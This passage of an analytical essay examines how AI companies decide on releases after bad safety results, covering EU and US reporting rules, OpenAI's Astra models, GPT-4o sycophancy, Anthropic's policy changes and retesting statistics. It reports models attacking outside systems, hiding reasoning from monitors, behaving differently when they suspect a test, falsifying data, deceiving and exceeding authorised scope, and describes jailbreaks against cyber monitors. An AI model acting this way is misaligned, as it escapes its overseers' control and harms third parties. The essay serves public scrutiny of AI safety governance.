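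The company must explain that judgement in a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. That description must include whether outsiders, such as independent evaluators, influenced the decision, but it is not expressly required to include disagreement inside the company. An honest account of a contested decision would probably mention the dispute, but a brief one could name the bodies involved and omit what each advised.

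The AI Office can ask for more. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers. Signatories must keep supporting documentation for at least ten years after a model enters the market, so an official who suspected an override could ask for the SAG's recommendation years later. The official would need a reason to ask, and the public might not learn the answer, because companies need only publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

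OpenAI commits to revising a Model Report if there is good reason to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether the report needs updating.

### Washington

The US federal government has no equivalent public reporting rule. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not meant to create a licence. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that companies now face a licensing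 system in practice.

This lets the government stop releases, which California cannot do under SB 53, but it gives the public little information. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Some of what outsiders know comes from officials' remarks to journalists. For example, when OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The order does not require a company to tell the government or the public what its own reviewers recommended.

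### How much should outsiders know?

For the Astra release, OpenAI published the dates on which it first suspected and then confirmed Critical ability, many of the test scores, a summary of the safeguards and the findings of several outside testers. The public also knows that the SAG made a recommendation and leadership made the decision. But the sentence about the approval does not make clear what the SAG recommended, and no law requires OpenAI to say. If the SAG had asked for another month of testing and leadership had refused, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

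Security is a good reason to keep part of the record private. During its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack methods because the flaws might not yet have been fixed. A Safeguards Report that explained which attacks still got past the filters would be just as useful to criminals as those details.

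Companies can also argue that confidentiality makes reviewers more candid. A reviewer who expects a memo to appear in the newspapers or in a lawsuit may write it cautiously or raise the worst doubts only in conversation, so the written record would be less informative.

Neither argument justifies hiding that an override happened. A company could state in one line that it had launched a model against its safety group's recommendation, without revealing an attack method or quoting anybody's memo. Investors, customers and regulators could then ask why. Companies already do something similar with redactions. Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction in its public Risk Reports, and an outside reviewer can say whether the redactions are reasonable without revealing the redacted material.

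Even a one-line disclosure could backfire, though. An executive who knew that an override would become public might press the reviewers to soften their advice, or appoint more agreeable ones, to avoid having anything to disclose. Something similar may have happened with capability thresholds. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

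Someone who wants to check a decision later would therefore need the drafts and the dates on which reviewers changed their minds, as well as the final recommendation. Companies have much stronger grounds for withholding those papers from the public than from a regulator. In Europe, the AI Office can already demand documents like these, but only if the company wrote and kept them.

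## What have AI companies done when safety results were bad?

There are few public cases of an AI company deciding about a release after a bad safety result or a skipped safety review. Most involve OpenAI, but that may only reflect how much its former staff and directors have told journalists, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI behaves worse than its competitors.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, needed approval from a joint safety board before putting OpenAI's most capable models to new uses. Late that year, Microsoft tried out an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India without that approval.

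OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey that gives the former directors' side of the story. An OpenAI employee stopped one director in a hallway and brought it up after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found approval for only one.

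In 2024, Microsoft first told *The New York Times* that the Indian trial had not used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had. The accounts include no reason why the trial went ahead without approval.

Microsoft didn't wait for the review in this case, so there was no failed safety test and no waiver. A waiver would have left a decision that someone could question later. Instead, the directors depended on a hallway conversation to learn what had happened. The episode added to their distrust of Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within a week.

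### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

A week later, OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy.

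OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease. It launched because the trial users had responded well, and it later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision and doesn't name anyone.

The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. It could easily favour the same behaviour that training had encouraged. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The expert testers were the only people in the process likely to notice the problem, but they had no number to support their judgement.

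Based on what it had seen by Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good.

The promise makes it harder to dismiss a tester's doubts for lack of data, but testers still have no veto, because OpenAI decides whether a doubt is serious enough. By OpenAI's own account, it did not override a recommendation in April. Testers reported a concern, but nobody is said to have formally advised a delay.

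### GPT-6 Astra

The fullest public record concerns GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI published an account at almost every step from August 2026 onwards. The events began in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, then cleared jobs to resume one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

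OpenAI's separate pause on some Astra work, announced on 7 August, lasted longer. Eleven days later, a significant number of those jobs were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run.

OpenAI gave several reasons for slowing down, including the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating, although it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety, and told another journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The reason for the pause matters to anyone checking the decision later, because OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model at Critical until it had specified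 adequate safeguards. If executives paused only because they felt uneasy, they could resume whenever they chose.

As one of the new safeguards, OpenAI runs automated monitors whenever Astra uses tools inside the company. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause, whereas OpenAI's launch decisions depend on leadership's judgement. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

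On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and on 3 September it released the model, 27 days after the first warning. Leadership made the decision, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

#### The evidence for release

To support the decision, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

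This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the jailbreaks were designed to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra's results on that half don't simply reflect training against the same attacker. About 1 in 12 attempts still got past the model. The test left out the filters and monitors used with Astra in deployment. Four private companies attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

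OpenAI published no minimum refusal rate to go with the 91.5%, so outsiders cannot call it a pass or a failure.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would break rules by itself. It gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with a tempting target nearby that they had no permission to attack. OpenAI reported before the launch that Sol went after that target in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

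OpenAI also restricted the release of Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with approved defenders to follow. Ordinary users received a version with more safeguards, and OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work sometimes.

#### A model that is harder to monitor

Astra is harder to monitor than Sol partly because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day. In one set of tests, researchers told models to follow rules for their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was medium in length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

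OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests suggested it was less likely to misbehave than Sol. When OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own coding tasks in simulation, monitors flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

This argument is weaker if a model can hide its reasoning, because researchers then have less reason to trust tests in which it appears to behave well. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI partly addressed this by removing every case in which either model had mentioned the possibility, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But removing those cases doesn't account for suspicions the models didn't write down. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note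 to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests and found that Astra often mentioned being evaluated, so it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about the model's real inclinations.

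The drop in monitorability broke no published rule, so OpenAI needed no waiver to launch. It has since promised to create such a rule, writing in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model will behave well. It did not publish the limit, and until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed it.

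#### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and published a fuller report on 28 September. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into software that other people use. It did so more often than Sol and an older OpenAI model, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

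That seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the explanation may be how clearly the instructions set the limits. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A model can therefore be good at obeying stated restrictions and still take too much freedom when its instructions leave limits unstated, as people's instructions often do.

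The attacks harmed no real system, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block them. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it may not have behaved as it would in reality. Robert Kirk of AISI still called the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure in its reasoning and attacked anyway, including targets it had described as real.

OpenAI included AISI's main findings, which were bad, in the system card on launch day, so it knew about them when it released the model. But it left out the unfavourable comparison with Sol, which AISI made public 25 days later.

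### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its report, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this within hours. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions honestly. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a model that oversteps and then misreports what it did is harder to catch.

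OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The news came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers.

Jain's explanation does not settle who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would normally fall to Altman or his designee. The board's Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release, which would be its first publicly known use of the veto. Or Jain's own team might have recommended the cancellation and the executives agreed. The cancellation would show that the veto works if the committee stopped executives who wanted to launch, but not if everyone agreed.

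The two Astra decisions are consistent with each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor, arguing that it behaved better than Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, so OpenAI could not make that argument again. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, when it listed deception among the problems that could block a launch.

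But outsiders have only the company's word for how far the model fell short. OpenAI told journalists which way the two results had moved, which is much less detail than the scores and methods in a system card. California's law requires a transparency report only for models that a company releases, so the public may learn least about a release gate when it blocks a model.

OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new Astra model and devotes a page to a form of deception. If GPT-6.2 Astra was developed from the scrapped GPT-6.1, then OpenAI in effect fixed that model and released it under another number. That would be a good outcome, provided that the new model passed the same two evaluations at the same standard. To show this,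 OpenAI would need to publish both models' scores.

### Anthropic and the other companies

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of the model, even inside Anthropic. Apollo gave this advice because its tests found that the early version schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said that this version had been too ready to follow harmful instructions, and that the company had largely corrected the fault before the release.

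Anthropic fixed the problem, and Apollo's advice concerned a version that the company did not sell. Anthropic still told the public that a reviewer had recommended against deployment, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking abilities. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work, and stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic showed good judgement in withholding the model, but its rules would have allowed a general release.

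That August, Anthropic and OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet. But on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need a pause for its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In February, it had weakened its earlier commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

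Either company could be right about its own models, since their safeguards and incidents differed. The public has no common test for comparing them. Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that "pacing" should mean taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

Less is on record about the other large developers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later, so at launch outsiders could not tell whether any result had been bad. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model under development had hacked an outside system, and attributed this to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The incident was a serious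 containment failure, but it was not a decision about a release. The closest case at xAI is Grok Code Fast 1, for which the company played down a poor honesty result because of the model's intended use.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

No company publishes how many bad safety results it has had or how many releases followed them, so the public can't work out how often companies go ahead after a bad result. The known cases are a poor sample for estimating the rate because of how they became public.

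| Case | What happened to the release | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft began a trial without approval | An employee told a director, and journalists later reported it |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it within days | Users noticed the fault, and OpenAI then explained it |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic corrected the model and launched it | Anthropic's system card |
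| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic limited access, then released a safer version | Anthropic's announcements |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI delayed it, added safeguards and launched it | OpenAI's announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI cancelled it | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed |

The cases that companies announced themselves usually showed the company being careful. The unflattering cases became public because an employee talked or because millions of people could see the problem. A case in which an executive overruled a safety group and the model then caused no visible harm would appear in neither category. Such overrides could be the most common kind, or they could be very rare. None of the six cases includes a documented instance of a chief executive rejecting a safety group's recommendation, but because of how these cases came to light, that is weak evidence that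 such rejections are rare.

The cases show that companies can stop or delay a valuable product over safety results, as OpenAI did twice in two months, and can also launch one despite their own testers' doubts.

### Should the company be the one to decide?

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026), a journalist at the AI publication Transformer, says OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and says some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. He also argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a competitor that has fallen behind may be tempted to ignore safety concerns to catch up. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

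Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned the public's trust. Its agents have repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and after they accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials.

Investors can add to the pressure. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, although another investor defended the warnings as credible.

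A more cynical objection is that companies cancel or delay models for publicity, because a product too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Jackson accepts that such talk has helped AI companies, but he doubts that publicity explains this case. Investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, and OpenAI would have known that.

One reader commented under Jackson's article that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI made it. This is fair, since hardly anyone wants a government to force a company to launch a model it considers unsafe, but it doesn't mean the company alone should decide when to release one. Regulators already block drugs that companies want to sell, while leaving those companies free to drop any product.

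Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, gives OpenAI more credit. He told Axios that the August pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that without it even more of the company's researchers would leave. Several senior safety staff had already left by then, including Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems before Jain. If Freedman is right, the need to keep researchers gives a company a reason to resist pressure to launch. But this depends on researchers knowing about the bad results and being willing to resign over them, and the incentive weakens once the most worried people have left. Freedman also said that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

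Government officials making the decision would face the same ambiguous results as OpenAI, such as a model that behaves well in tests but often suspects it is being tested. They would also depend on the company for access to the model and for most of the test data. AISI's work on Astra shows that a public body can find problems before a launch and report them in less favourable terms than the company does. But OpenAI was still free to release the model, which it did on 3 September.

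## How can a failure become a pass without a waiver?

No company in the cases above published a waiver for a failed safety test. A company doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a bad result is inconclusive, that the rule means something else, or that the rule should change. It can also point to a competitor with weaker safeguards or rerun the test. There can be good reasons for each of these steps, but none of them creates a record of a waiver.

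### Judgement about thresholds

A model that reaches one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds has not necessarily crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests are.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, describes three cybersecurity tests: hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. The puzzles have scripted solutions, and the networks lack the defences of a well-protected target. OpenAI therefore treats high scores on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating.

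The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, did as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the puzzles and almost as well on the web flaws (87% against 90%), but it completed 53% of the network attacks, against 80% for the newer model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High. A model can therefore reach the indicative threshold on one test and trigger no new duty. OpenAI then used the same discretion cautiously with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating it as High without definitive evidence because it could not rule out that the model was High.

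Developers also judge how much a broken safeguard matters. Before the launch, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the automated monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on every request in a set. They found six that worked on all six sample requests, and 14 that worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' six were "not blocking" because of the nature of the jailbreaks and the other safeguards around the model, and promised to fix them.

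That may have been right, since a user who got past the monitor could still lose their account. But OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks would have stopped the launch, so nobody can call six a failure. It did state plainly that the SAG had found the safeguards sufficient, but it made no such plain statement in the GPT-6 Astra system card seven months later.

A company that decides when a model has crossed a threshold also decides when its own duties begin. OpenAI's duty to halt development applies only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. After the warning about Astra on 7 August 2026, OpenAI let some Astra jobs continue if they met its new security requirements. It did not call the model Critical until 1 September, when it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

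OpenAI therefore never publicly called a model Critical without also calling its safeguards sufficient. The evidence may simply have taken three weeks to gather, and OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra in the meantime. But outsiders cannot tell whether the framework's duty to halt had already begun on 7 August.

Critics raised a similar question in July about the models that broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that safety experts thought the break-in might mean OpenAI had already passed its own limits. OpenAI later called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, the first model it had designated Critical.

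### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also accept a test result but dispute what the rule then requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 began to require large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

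The missing safeguards were meant to protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The disagreement concerns two neighbouring columns in a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, with no exceptions listed. The risk column describes how a model with High cyber abilities could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

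OpenAI argued that the phrase in the risk column also limits the safeguards column. On this reading, a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy needs no extra protection against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it in a later version. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

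Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, Gallagher writes that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

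The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular, and a model can improve without becoming dangerous.

OpenAI's reading of the table is possible, but an appendix to the framework counts against it. The appendix lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has controlled the risk from a misaligned model. A lack of autonomy is therefore an argument to make in a Safeguards Report, where the SAG can check the evidence, and not an obvious reason to skip the safeguards. Such a report would have been hard to write because OpenAI monitored its own staff's use after the fact, which the company acknowledged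 would not have been adequate for a report on internal use.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a launch. OpenAI published its reading of the rule on launch day, so critics could challenge it. But that reading narrowed the rule for a model OpenAI was already releasing, without changing the framework's text. There was no waiver because OpenAI said the model did not need one.

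Anthropic planned for such disputes in the May 2025 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, then try to clarify the text in the next edition. This at least established who would decide, but the same two executives also approved releases.

Companies can also disagree with critics about whether a rule covers a release. Google promises new risk tests when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini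 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, the public used a new model for a week while Google cited tests of the old one. Google has not confirmed this in the replies that Gallagher reports.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic has loosened its rules several times and has usually said so. It keeps a changelog with the reasons for changes, and its board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

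| Edition | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model is far from a threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | A higher threshold for weapons development |
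| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Theft by employees adds little to the risks in question | Nothing listed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause if it could not meet its safeguards | Tests are ambiguous, and one company cannot meet the highest standards alone | Regular Risk Reports, public goals and some outside review |

Version 2.2 attracted suspicion because Anthropic published it on 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under the standard it had just narrowed. That standard, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It includes protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's filters.

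The earlier edition explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state. An insider counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons lies in many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they did not affect the risk much. For AI that automates research, it worried about sabotage by the AI, which does not require theft.

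Anthropic's argument about weapons depends on employees being unlikely to put the weights online, because such a leak could give large numbers of people an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. A leak may be unlikely, but Anthropic does not say in the changelog whether its security would have met the earlier wording, which is what an outsider would most want to know. If the security fell short, the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer instead approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and they had to share the plan with the board and the trust. This would have left a record that the model did not yet meet the standard.

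Version 3.0 was a bigger change. It replaced Anthropic's commitment to restrict a model, and pause the training of comparable or stronger ones, if it could not protect them adequately. One of Anthropic's three reasons was that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

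Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had begun to favour competitiveness over safety. Finally, it thought that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its next safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. It replaced the commitment with public goals and promised to grade its own progress towards them.

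Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described the same incentive as Williams and Freund. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Gallagher uses Karnofsky's account to argue that companies should not judge themselves. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, that document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. She says Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without legal consequences because the promise was never in the document that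 the law enforces.

Karnofsky and his critics agree that a strict rule puts pressure on whoever decides whether it applies. Anthropic relaxed the rule, while the critics would take the decision away from the company. An independent judge would relieve that pressure without weakening the rule. But Anthropic would still fall behind its competitors if it paused alone, so independent judgement would work best if it applied to them too.

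In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so a model can no longer fail the framework for being dangerously persuasive. OpenAI decided that this risk did not fit its new criteria for severe harm, and that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, society could not cope with the most extreme persuasive abilities described in the old framework, even with advance warning.

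### If a competitor goes first

A failure can also become a pass under OpenAI's clause on competitors, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a less careful developer. It may do so only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done and share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger.

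The reasoning is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a filter on OpenAI's model may protect very few people while frustrating legitimate users. The public acknowledgement also makes this route easier to check than a private judgement about a test.

But OpenAI makes the risk assessment itself, and it is easy to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. A second model with the same rating could also be cheaper, more reliable or available to many more people than the first. If several companies each conclude that they would add only a little risk, the total could still be large.

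OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. Under the framework, the SAG should consider the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A reviewer might decide that a weak filter is good enough because a competitor has none. OpenAI would then have met its ordinary standard, and the condition about public acknowledgement would not apply. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra's release, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight the SAG gave to competing models.

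Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic could invoke it earlier than OpenAI could invoke its own, as soon as a competitor was about to cross a threshold. Anthropic did not promise to remain more protective, but it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Its current policy has a firmer check, requiring the board and the trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument.

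### Running the test again

Chance affects test results, so a company can sometimes turn a failure into a pass by rerunning the test without changing anything. In the invented company's test, the model could comply with at most 10 of 1,000 harmful requests (1%), and it complied with 14.

An executive could first argue that the model had not clearly broken the limit. The 1,000 requests are a sample of everything users might ask, so the model's true rate of compliance may be higher or lower than 1.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to about 2.3%, which includes the 1% limit. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, a score of 14 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of a score of 14 or fewer at the top. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would score 14 or more about 13% of the time.

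The calculation is correct, but it also shows that the true rate could be more than twice the limit. Whether the model passes now depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must show at this level of confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the model passes only if it complies with 3 or fewer of the 1,000 requests. If the safety team must show that the rate is above 1%, the model fails only if it complies with at least 18. For any count from 4 to 17, neither side can prove its case, so the side without the burden of proof wins. The company's actual rule avoids this argument because it limits the count itself to 10, and the model complied with 14 requests.

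The executive could then ask for another run with 1,000 new requests of the same kind. Suppose that the true rate is 1.4%, the best estimate from the first run. The chance that the model complies with exactly *k* requests is

C(1000, *k*) × 0.014^*k* × 0.986^(1000 − *k*),

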